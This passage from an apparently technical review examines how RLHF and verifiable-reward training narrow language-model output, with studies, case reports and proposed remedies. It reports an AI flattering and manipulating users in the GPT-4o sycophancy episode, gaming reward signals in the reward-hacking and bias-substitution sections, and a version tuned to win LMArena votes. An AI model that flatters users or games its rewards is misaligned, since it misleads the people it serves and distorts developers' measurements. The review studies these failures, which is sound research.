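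The 66.8% measures how much the poems differ, and doesn't show that they are the poems the base model would have written. A model writing five poems in one reply can also see the earlier ones and avoid repeating them, which it can't do across separate calls. To check how much the probabilities add, Zhang and colleagues included a plain request for a list. People rated the diversity of pairs of outputs from 1 to 4:

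| Task | Separate requests | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list gave nearly all of the improvement for jokes, but most of the improvement for poems and stories came only when the prompt also asked for probabilities.

### Random strings

Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* describes another method, which is to prompt the model to write a random string and then work out its answer from the string. For a coin flip, the model could add up the character codes and choose heads if the total is even.

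The characters don't have to be perfectly random for this to work. If each of ten characters independently had an even code 80% of the time, their total would be even 50.3% of the time, because the biases largely cancel out. This may explain why Sakana's method succeeds where Jang and colleagues' step-by-step algorithm failed. Their algorithm relied on the model to produce a random number, but GPT-4o returned 7 in 97% of calls when asked for a number from 1 to 10.

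Sakana AI reports that the method reduced bias in many models, and that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 came close to true random sampling. The method also beat other approaches in all six categories of NoveltyBench, a test of diverse generation, without lowering quality.

### Repeated attempts and verifiable rewards

For problems with checkable answers, researchers can look for hidden solutions by sampling many times. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

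$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of its attempts and another in 1%. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would solve 96% of the problems on average, and the trained model 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained on verifiable rewards. The trained versions were better at maths on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them once k, the number of attempts, reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at k = 128. Tests of programming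 and visual reasoning gave similar results.

With so many attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model solved least often. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), which in theory should preserve variety, left accuracy on a single attempt about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

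These rewards check whether the answer is right and, at most, whether it follows a particular format. A preference for one writing style therefore probably didn't cause the lost coverage, and reward training can evidently narrow a model without such a preference. If a chatbot loses coverage after RLHF, that alone is weak evidence that its reward model favoured a style.

### Why rare solutions disappear

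Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that the losses from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) are concentrated on problems that the base model solves only occasionally. The optimal policy would make right answers to these problems more likely, but training typically samples only about eight answers to each problem. If the model is right 1% of the time, all eight will be wrong in 92% of cases. Their rewards then tie, so GRPO provides no learning signal for that problem. Updates on other problems change the same parameters and can make the rare right answer even rarer.

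Further training on problems the model can already solve seems to make this worse. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of maths problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, average accuracy on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

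### Whether training adds new abilities

Yue and colleagues also conclude that this training adds no new reasoning ability, because the base model could already produce the trained model's solutions. Yuan and colleagues disagree. They followed the problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the total solved still fell because the model lost more than it gained. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on harder benchmarks. However, failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model with a one in 500 chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 about 60% of the time.

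*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that making existing skills more reliable can itself create new abilities. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it will solve the problem about once in 27,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it will succeed about 12% of the time, so the model can now solve a problem that was out of reach in practice, without learning any new step.

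Later evidence suggests such gains are small in models that have already learned to reason at length. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with the reasoning models they started from. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or from being right more often on problems the starting model could sometimes solve. Problems the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and 3.5% of these apparent gains held up. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly finds that training changes a model's outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

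The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a consensus that training mostly improves the choice among solutions on problems the base model can already solve, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability.

### Solutions that the model no longer starts

A model may still be able to carry out a solution that never appears in thousands of its attempts. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines a few numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every valid solution, so the researchers knew exactly which ones were missing from the model's attempts.

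In one experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model was trained with verifiable rewards. Between steps 50 and 275, its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of all valid solutions that it found in 320 attempts fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. The share also fell by a large amount on 58 problems that the model could solve at both steps, so the drop wasn't only due to the model forgetting how to solve harder problems.

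Zhou and Li then wrote the first number and operation, for example "Let me try: 4 *", and left the rest to the model. It completed a solution of the chosen kind 21.2% of the time with this opening and 1.8% without it. For 28 openings that had disappeared from its 320 attempts, it reached a valid solution 53% of the time, compared with 48% at step 50. The model could still carry out these solutions but no longer started them. The opening is also a hint, because the program had checked that it could lead to a solution. But the model had the same hint at step 50, so the hint doesn't explain why it was still as good at completing these solutions after training.

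Other attempts to recover the solutions were less successful. On 100 puzzles with 64 attempts each, the results were:

| Change to the trained model | Valid solutions found | Accuracy on one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 27.8% |
| Prompt asks for a different method | 12.5% | 28.2% |
| Temperature raised from 0.7 to 1.0 | 12.7% | 26.4% |
| Later layers blended with those from step 50 | 15.2% | 30.5% |
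| Half the attempts made by the step-50 model | 21.1% | 16.1% |

Blending the layers recovered more variety than prompting did, without reducing accuracy. But it requires the weights from earlier in training, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

Full-length maths problems gave similar results. When Zhou and Li supplied first calculations that the base model had used but the trained model no longer did, the trained model succeeded in 85% of attempts on GSM8K and 71% on the harder MATH500. They also found that training with verifiable rewards doesn't always reduce coverage. Across six maths benchmarks, Olmo 3's pass@64 rose from 78.1% after SFT to 82.8% after reinforcement learning.

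### How much prompting can undo

Prompting recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity for poems, but very few of the missing Countdown solutions. Prompting seems to work best when the model can list its options before choosing one. In Countdown, a request for a different method doesn't specify which unusual first step to take.

The recovered variety can also make better training data. Zhang and colleagues used different prompts to generate sets of 1,000 maths questions, then fine-tuned three small models on each set. Average accuracy on three maths tests was 36.1% with verbalised sampling, 34.3% with plain lists and 30.6% with separate requests. It was 32.8% without fine-tuning, so training on the repetitive questions from separate requests made the models slightly worse.

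In creative writing, asking for several responses at once, either as a plain list or through basic verbalised sampling, lowered quality somewhat. Larger models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less quality than smaller ones and gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity. Adding step-by-step reasoning or several rounds of requests to the verbalised sampling prompt improved quality in the larger models. Asking for too many responses in one call made them worse, so Zhang and colleagues usually asked for five.

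Someone who wants only one story still has to generate all five and choose between them. They also have to know that the model's default stories lack variety, which they can't tell from a single good story.

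## Reports from deployed chatbots

People who use a chatbot every day read enough of its answers to notice repeated habits of style. Their complaints have led developers to investigate several of these habits and sometimes to publish what they found. These accounts are valuable because developers can inspect the rewards and training data, which outsiders rarely see.

### OpenAI's goblins

The best-documented case of a stylistic habit traced to a reward is ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "goblin". After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI started checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked the team to count those words too. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch and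 use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the team didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

Mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4. OpenAI investigated again and found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

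Some of this came from the instructions. The prompt for the Nerdy personality told the model to be playful and to treat the world as complex and strange, which might lead any model to mention goblins occasionally. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI took outputs from reinforcement learning and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others for the same task that didn't. The reward OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs that mentioned the creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

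That figure is a share of datasets, not of answers, and it doesn't measure the size of the advantage. The comparison also didn't hold the rest of the wording constant. Outputs with a goblin may have been more playful throughout, and may have scored higher for that rather than for the word "goblin". Training would have made the word more likely in either case, because reinforcement learning raises the probability of everything in a high-scoring output.

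### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. It then tracked how often the creatures appeared during training with and without that prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers that mentioned a goblin had tripled from 3% to 9%, the share of other answers that did so might have risen from 0.1% to 0.3%.

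OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from one setting to the other, which the formula for the optimal policy can't explain. A second reward that favoured creatures everywhere could also have produced the parallel rise. The audit makes this less likely, because only the Nerdy reward stood out, but settling the question would take a training run without that reward, and OpenAI reports none.

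OpenAI also describes a slower route, in which a model's own outputs become training data:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a distinctive word.
3. The model uses the word more often during reinforcement learning.
4. Developers reuse some of those outputs as examples for SFT.
5. The model that learns from them produces the word even more readily.

Suppose a word appears in 1% of answers and each round of reinforcement learning doubles its share. If every new model started at 1%, the share would never exceed 2%. If each model instead starts from the share its predecessor reached, five rounds take it to 32%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a reward with little effect in one round could have a large effect over several. The loop can also preserve a habit after the reward is removed, because SFT imitates the examples regardless of why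 an earlier model wrote them.

OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The search establishes that the habit had entered the data, but it doesn't establish how much of GPT-5.5's behaviour came from those examples.

OpenAI's account is evidence that example answers can carry a rewarded habit from one model to another. The loss of variety in Olmo 3 Think during SFT may therefore have begun with a reward used to train one of its teacher models.

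### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Thinking then mentioned creatures such as goblins and gremlins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured these creatures and filtered out training data that contained them. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though ChatGPT never offered Nerdy with GPT-5.5.

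OpenAI employees noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures as soon as they tried the model in Codex, the company's coding tool. OpenAI added an instruction that listed these creatures and told the model not to mention them, or any other animal, unless doing so was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction suppressed the habit but did not remove it from the model. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who prefer to keep the goblin references.

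The case is strong evidence that a reward favoured one style and good evidence that training amplified the preference, but it is almost no evidence that capability suffered. OpenAI reports no loss of capability, and contrasts the habit with faults that appear as a failing evaluation or a sudden change in a training metric. The closest thing to an error is an anecdote in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something more like a goblin. OpenAI found that a verbal habit had spread, but did not find that whole answers had become alike, so the case is much milder than that of a model that turns every story into a wedding.

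### The over-agreeable GPT-4o

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because the model had become sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI weights and combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI says that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that it can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened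 its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can be enough to shift a model from frank answers to agreeable ones. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, so suppose that the main signal scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than an agreeable one, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeable answer 0.5 higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the frank answer leads by 0.14 overall. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it trails by 0.02. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.05, the optimal policy gives the frank answer 94% of the time under the first weights and 40% under the second. The thumbs signal scored the answers the same way in both cases, so an audit of that signal alone would not have revealed when it would outweigh the main signal.

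OpenAI's checks before the launch mostly looked good. Its automatic evaluations covered areas including maths, coding, chat and personality, but none of the evaluations required for deployment tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new model to a small number of users and compares their responses, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the evaluations and the A/B test and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

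The A/B test had a weakness because OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other results, in such tests, and the update had been trained partly on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to get approval by agreeing with people would be expected to do well.

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the model's sycophancy clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also promised users a choice of default personalities. OpenAI later trained the Nerdy personality for a feature of this kind.

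Neither account gives a figure for how sycophantic the model became, how similar its answers were or whether it made more factual errors. The experiments on warm models make such errors plausible, but OpenAI documented a harmful change in tone and judgement without testing whether anything else had got worse. It also withdrew the whole update at once, so the rollback doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs signal.

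### The Llama 4 version that few could download

Public votes can influence chatbots much as a thumbs-up button does. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025, its announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena's ranking of chatbots. That score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version Meta released.

The wording was easy to miss. Willison's *Initial impressions of Llama 4* first put Maverick in second place on LMArena, then added a correction explaining that the ranked model wasn't the one Meta had released. Other users noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen in the ranking, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

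LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, including the prompts, answers and votes. It also announced a change to its rules in a statement about Meta's customisation of the entry for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). The old rules hadn't specifically forbidden customised versions, according to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

The rankings give some idea of how much the customisation mattered. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version fell from second place to fifth when LMArena controlled for style. The version Meta released ranked 32nd a week after the launch. Many models had similar scores, so the gap of 30 places exaggerates the difference in how often people preferred them, but it is still much larger than the three-place drop from controlling for style. The rest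 of the gap could reflect aspects of style that the control didn't measure, better content, or differences in training unrelated to votes.

Meta didn't explain how it had customised the model, so we can't trace the result to a particular reward as we can with the goblins. Meta also didn't compare the accuracy of the two versions in its announcement. The released Maverick answered 28.1% of questions about long stories correctly at 120,000 tokens, against 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but that version didn't have the chattier style, so we can't attribute its low score to tuning for votes.

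In the same announcement, Meta said it found that SFT and DPO could "over-constrain the model", limiting exploration during reinforcement learning and reducing accuracy in reasoning, programming and maths. Meta therefore removed more than half of its SFT data, the examples that other Llama models had classified as easy, and kept both stages light. This supports the idea that narrowing a model early can reduce its accuracy later. However, Meta gives no figures for the loss and attributes it to excessive constraint in general, without mentioning style.

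A developer can also favour a popular style without training on votes, by testing several private versions and releasing the one that voters like best. This is best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of answers. After *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised the ranking's reliability, Arena replied that any developer may test several versions, and that picking the luckiest of 50 after 3,000 votes would inflate a score by only about 11 points. A model with that lead would win about 51.6% of contests, and the lead would fade as new votes came in. But this estimate covers only luck, and if a version wins because voters prefer its style, its lead will persist as votes accumulate.

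### Claude's dense prose

Training signals other than human approval can also produce a recognisable style. In September 2026, Jackson Kernion, who works on fine-tuning Claude at Anthropic, explained why many users thought Claude's writing had got worse after Opus 4.6. The Chinese news report *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (IT之家, 2026) summarises his explanation. Anthropic had concentrated more on maths and code in later models, and had trained them heavily on writing technical explanations for other AI models. Some rewards favoured text that models understand well, and others favoured text that people understand. As the rewards for text suited to models gained influence, Claude's prose became too dense for human readers.

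The prover-verifier games had the opposite effect, perhaps because the verifier was a small model that needed short steps. But the readers in Kernion's account have far more working memory than a person does.

Outside measurements fit parts of this explanation. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) found that frontier models overuse several constructions that slow readers down, including nouns turned into verbs and clauses that leave out "that". The models differed noticeably from one another, and the effect was smaller in essays than in conversations. Clark and colleagues also suspect that training for maths, code and reasoning contributes, according to *AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026). But they measured only finished text, so they can't identify the reward responsible.

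Kernion said that Opus 5.5 struck a better balance, but did not claim that it wrote better than Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) describes an analysis in which Graphite, a marketing agency, compared AI-written articles with human ones on 9,974 matched topics. Opus 5.5 scored 0.052 on a measure of how far a model's word use departs from people's, 19% lower than Opus 5's score of 0.064. Graphite still found 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns that Opus 5.5 used at least twice as often as people did. Sounding more human is different from being easier to read, and neither is a measure of how much one answer differs from the next.

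### What users notice and what they miss

Deployed chatbots give more answers than any experiment can collect, which exposes even rare habits. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. If each user had received one answer a week, a habit that appeared in one answer in 10,000 would have reached 50,000 people a week. Insiders can then trace the habit from live traffic back to the reward scores, as OpenAI did with the goblins.

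Companies seldom run the experiment that would confirm what caused a fault in their chatbot, because their priority is to fix it. OpenAI removed the goblin reward and filtered the data together, which makes it hard to tell how much each change helped. In a controlled test, a company would train two models that differed only in the suspected reward, then compare their variety and accuracy as well as their use of one word.

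The cases also over-represent habits that are easy to spot. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) describes an exchange from July 2025 in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, asked a user whether to delete some code. The user typed "Yes please", and it replied "You're absolutely right!" The bug report became famous because the mismatch was funny. The word "goblin" stands out for a similar reason, but few people would notice if a chatbot used "however" 175% more often.

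Loss of variety across users is even harder to notice, because users rarely see one another's answers. People who enjoy being flattered also have little reason to complain. A chatbot's style may therefore have narrowed even if nobody has reported it, and we can't estimate from the published cases how often biased rewards are to blame.

Developers may begin to disclose unexpected behaviour more regularly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary process for publishing such cases, along with six reports from the previous six months. Developers can still report a model's habit only if someone notices it or they routinely measure style during training.

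## Trials of remedies: changing the reward or the training objective

A remedy can also test what caused the problem. If developers remove one suspected cause, leave the rest of the training unchanged, and variety returns without any loss of quality, then that cause contributed to the collapse, and the model did not have to lose variety to gain quality. Researchers have tried correcting the reward, changing the objective, and rewarding the model for variety.

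### What a stronger penalty costs

The simplest remedies are a stronger KL penalty and shorter training. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the two had the same effect on quality. Both limit everything the model learns from the reward, including the useful part, a drawback that Dierking and colleagues describe as "discarding the good with the bad".

The earlier example of lists and prose shows the cost. Lists are the less accurate style, but the reward gives 0.5 for a list and only 0.2 for a right answer. The formula for the optimal policy then gives these results:

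| Training | Share of lists | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 10% | 68% |
| Biased reward, β = 0.1 | 93% | 89% |
| Biased reward, β = 0.5 | 22% | 74% |
| Reward without the list bonus, β = 0.1 | 8% | 94% |

The stronger penalty restores most of the prose but loses most of the gain in accuracy. Removing the bonus for lists restores the prose and also raises accuracy, so a targeted correction is much better if developers can make one.

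The penalty also doesn't reliably preserve variety in practice. When Kirk and colleagues strengthened it, their model's summaries of the same post became less varied. In training with verifiable rewards, some researchers have instead weakened or replaced the penalty so that the policy can reach solutions the reference model rarely writes. According to *SAGE* (2026), this can improve pass@k, but it often makes training unstable and leads to reward hacking or lower accuracy on a single attempt.

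### Editing the reward model

Shinoda and colleagues developed a way to correct a reward model without retraining it. It has five steps:

1. Choose the features that should not affect the score. They chose length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text and overlap with the wording of the prompt.
2. Run the reward model on 500 examples and record the activation of every neuron after the last token.
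3. For each feature, find the neurons whose activations rise or fall most consistently with it.
4. Record the median activation of each of these neurons.
5. When scoring new answers, replace the activations of these neurons with their medians.

After the edit, a long answer and a short one produce the same values in the edited neurons, so those neurons can't directly add to the gap between the scores. The edit changed 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, the smallest of the three reward models, and less than 0.1% of those in FsfairX. In the example about autumn leaves, it moved the correct answer ahead of the one that invents a hormone.

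The effect on benchmarks was much smaller. The table compares the edit with two simpler corrections for FsfairX on RM-Bench, where style favours the wrong answer on the hard split. One correction subtracts a fixed penalty for each character, and the other uses regression to estimate how the score depends on length, then subtracts the estimate.

| FsfairX | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
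| Uncorrected | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| Edited neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| Length regression | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |

The edit barely changed FsfairX's bias. The regression reversed it, so FsfairX did better when the right answer was the plainer one. The edit raised GRM's accuracy on the hard split by about two points.

Shinoda and colleagues also used the edited reward models to choose training pairs for DPO. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, Llama 3's length-controlled win rate rose from 37.5% to 41.9% with GRM and from 37.8% to 39.5% with FsfairX. Gemma 2 gained 0.4 points with GRM and 2.4 with FsfairX. Changes in TruthfulQA scores ranged from −0.3 to +1.0 points.

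The gains with FsfairX are hard to attribute to reduced bias. FsfairX preferred the longer answer in 63% of the training pairs both before and after the edit, and its preference for bold text grew slightly. The edit may have changed its choices in some other way, or the gains may be partly noise.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) edits the last step of the reward model's calculation. A typical reward model multiplies its final hidden state by a list of weights to get the score. Liu and colleagues collected pairs in which the reward model wrongly scored a flawed answer above a good one, and averaged the difference between the two answers' hidden states to get a direction associated with these errors. They removed the part of the weights that points in that direction. If the weights were 3 in the error direction and 4 in an unrelated one, the full edit would leave 0 and 4.

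The edits targeted faults in answers about law, policy and compliance, such as removing necessary caveats. The edited reward models chose the better answer 15 to 36 points more often on these faults. On a separate category, in which polished writing hides a flaw, accuracy rose for three of the eight reward models, fell for four and stayed the same for one. On chat questions in RM-Bench's hard split, it rose for seven of the eight. An edit aimed at one kind of fault can therefore help or hurt with another. These tests use fixed pairs of answers, so they don't show what a policy would learn from the edited scores.

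### When removing one bias strengthens another

The length penalty had a side effect in the experiments by Shinoda and colleagues. When Gemma 2 learned from GRM's choices with the penalty, its answers were 22% shorter than without it, but their average number of exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to 0.66. The same penalty on FsfairX did not have this side effect.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that this is a general risk. Features such as length, confidence and flattery tend to occur together, so when developers stop rewarding one, training may exploit another. They tested this by training Llama 3.2 3B against a Skywork reward model with three strengths of length penalty, repeating each run four times:

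| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU didn't change, but the model's confidence became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their levels from before training, so the penalty caused this decline.

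Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to score low. This explains the rise in confidence well, but the fall in accuracy could have a simpler cause. Models answer TriviaQA questions in their own words, and a model penalised for length may leave out the reasoning it needs to reach the right answer. In either case, the penalty had its intended effect but made the model worse.

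They also prove that no test on a fixed collection of answers can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. This is because a correction's effect depends on the policy. For example, short answers in the collection may be no more confident than long ones. But if a model shortens its answers mainly by dropping caveats, which the collection doesn't show, rewarding brevity will make it sound more certain.

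The length regression from the previous table illustrates the gap. Lamparth and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to five reward models. Across a whole benchmark, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, which matter more for training, the four strongest reward models all ended up penalising length, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before.

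None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out such a substitution. They recommend optimising against the corrected reward from at least two different starting models, and tracking length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. These checks would catch the TriviaQA loss but could still miss mode collapse, because they compare averages. For example, if half of a model's answers are 100 tokens long and half are 300, training could make every answer 200 tokens long without changing the average.

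### Monitoring style at Meta

Developers can also watch for new biases throughout training. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed 15 versions of the model behind these characters, starting from Llama 3.1.

The team monitors a changing list of features, including length, formatting, number of emojis and phrases such as "I feel like...". It compares how often each appears in preferred and rejected answers, to find those that a reward model could learn to favour. It makes the same comparison when a reward model selects answers as SFT examples. It also checks the policy after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning to see which stage changed the policy's style.

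Before training the reward model, the team also filters the answer pairs using limits on features such as the difference in length or number of emojis. Human raters separately mark templated responses, which repeat patterns or phrases found in other conversations. This check is unusually relevant to mode collapse because most rating schemes judge each answer alone.

Version 12 still went wrong. The reward model preferred it to its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from users, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. When Meta released version 12 to some users, the amount of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting the reward model, and the team now tries to keep such win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%.

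That limit is a form of early stopping, with high scores from the reward model as the warning sign. The next three versions stayed within it, and engagement improved again. But the data and models also changed between versions, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the limit or the style checks. Engagement is also a poor measure of accuracy, because people may enjoy talking to a character that is wrong.

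### Mode-anchored reward augmentation

Correcting the reward doesn't help when right answers have the same reward, because the optimal policy then keeps the reference model's ratio between their probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which changes the rewards just enough to cancel that ratio.

MARA first separates good answers from bad ones by their reward. Among the good answers, it picks one that the reference model considers likely, called the anchor $z$. Every good answer $y$ then gets a new reward:

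$$r'(x,y) = r(x,z) + \beta\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The rarer a good answer is under the reference model, the larger its bonus. Bad answers keep their original reward. Putting $r'$ into the formula for the optimal policy cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, so all good answers end up equally likely.

Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 49.5% of the time and by method B 0.5% of the time, and is wrong in the other half of its attempts. For simplicity, treat each method as a single answer. At β = 0.1, the results are:

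| | Reference model | Ordinary reward | Ordinary optimum | MARA reward | MARA optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 49.5% | 1 | 99% | 1 | 50% |
| Method B | 0.5% | 1 | 1% | 1.46 | 50% |
| Wrong | 50% | 0 | 0.005% | 0 | 0.002% |

B's bonus is 0.1 × ln 99, or about 0.46. At β = 0.001 it would be less than 0.005, but the optimum would still be an even split. Accuracy doesn't drop in this ideal case, because MARA moves probability only between correct answers.

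GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA improved quality and diversity in language models and in models that design molecules. The language tasks included some with verifiable rewards and some without. The gains support their explanation of mode collapse, since MARA changed only the rewards and added no separate measure of diversity.

MARA's formula limits it in three ways. The policy learns about B only when it samples B, and only about 4% of groups of eight attempts would include it. MARA also evens out probability across individual texts rather than ideas, so an idea that the model can phrase in ten ways gets ten times the share of an idea with one phrasing. Because each extra token lowers a text's probability, longer good answers also tend to get larger bonuses.

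MARA's effect on a biased reward depends on the score developers set as the threshold for a good answer. If good prose and good lists both score above it, MARA ignores the half-point advantage of lists, so that advantage no longer counts against prose. MARA does not help prose that the reward model's bias pushes below the threshold. A low threshold protects more styles, but MARA then treats excellent and merely acceptable answers alike.

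Sinha and colleagues make a related change to the objective by dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability under the policy. Training still reinforces common outcomes more often, but by less each time. Ideally, each outcome's probability then becomes proportional to its reward. In the earlier toy example, with a reward of 1 for "wedding" and 0.5 for "party", the probability of "wedding" would level off at two-thirds. A KL penalty is then not needed to prevent collapse, and only determines how close the policy stays to its starting point.

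### Separate control of entropy

In 2025, Slocum and colleagues proposed controlling the two parts of the KL penalty separately: its reward for entropy and its reward for text that the reference model finds likely. With weight $\beta_H$ on entropy and $\beta_C$ on likely text, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,\beta_C/\beta_H}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta_H}\right)$$

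If the two weights are equal, this is the ordinary formula. Separate weights help when raters prefer typical text. In the earlier example of three coffee jokes, with a typicality bias of 0.5 and β = 0.1, the most common joke rose from 50% to 95%. Raising only the entropy weight to 0.6 cancels the bias exactly and returns the joke to 50%. Raising the whole KL penalty to 0.6 would lower it only to 63%.

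Both changes reduce the weight of real differences in usefulness to one-sixth of what it was, but separate control recovers more variety for the same loss. Too much weight on entropy would eventually make unlikely nonsense more common too.

### Matching a chosen mix of views

Dierking and colleagues let developers specify the mix they want. For questions on which people reasonably disagree, a developer might decide that half the answers should favour planning a trip and half should favour flexibility. Training then maximises

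$$\mathbb{E}[r] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \;-\; \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,q)$$

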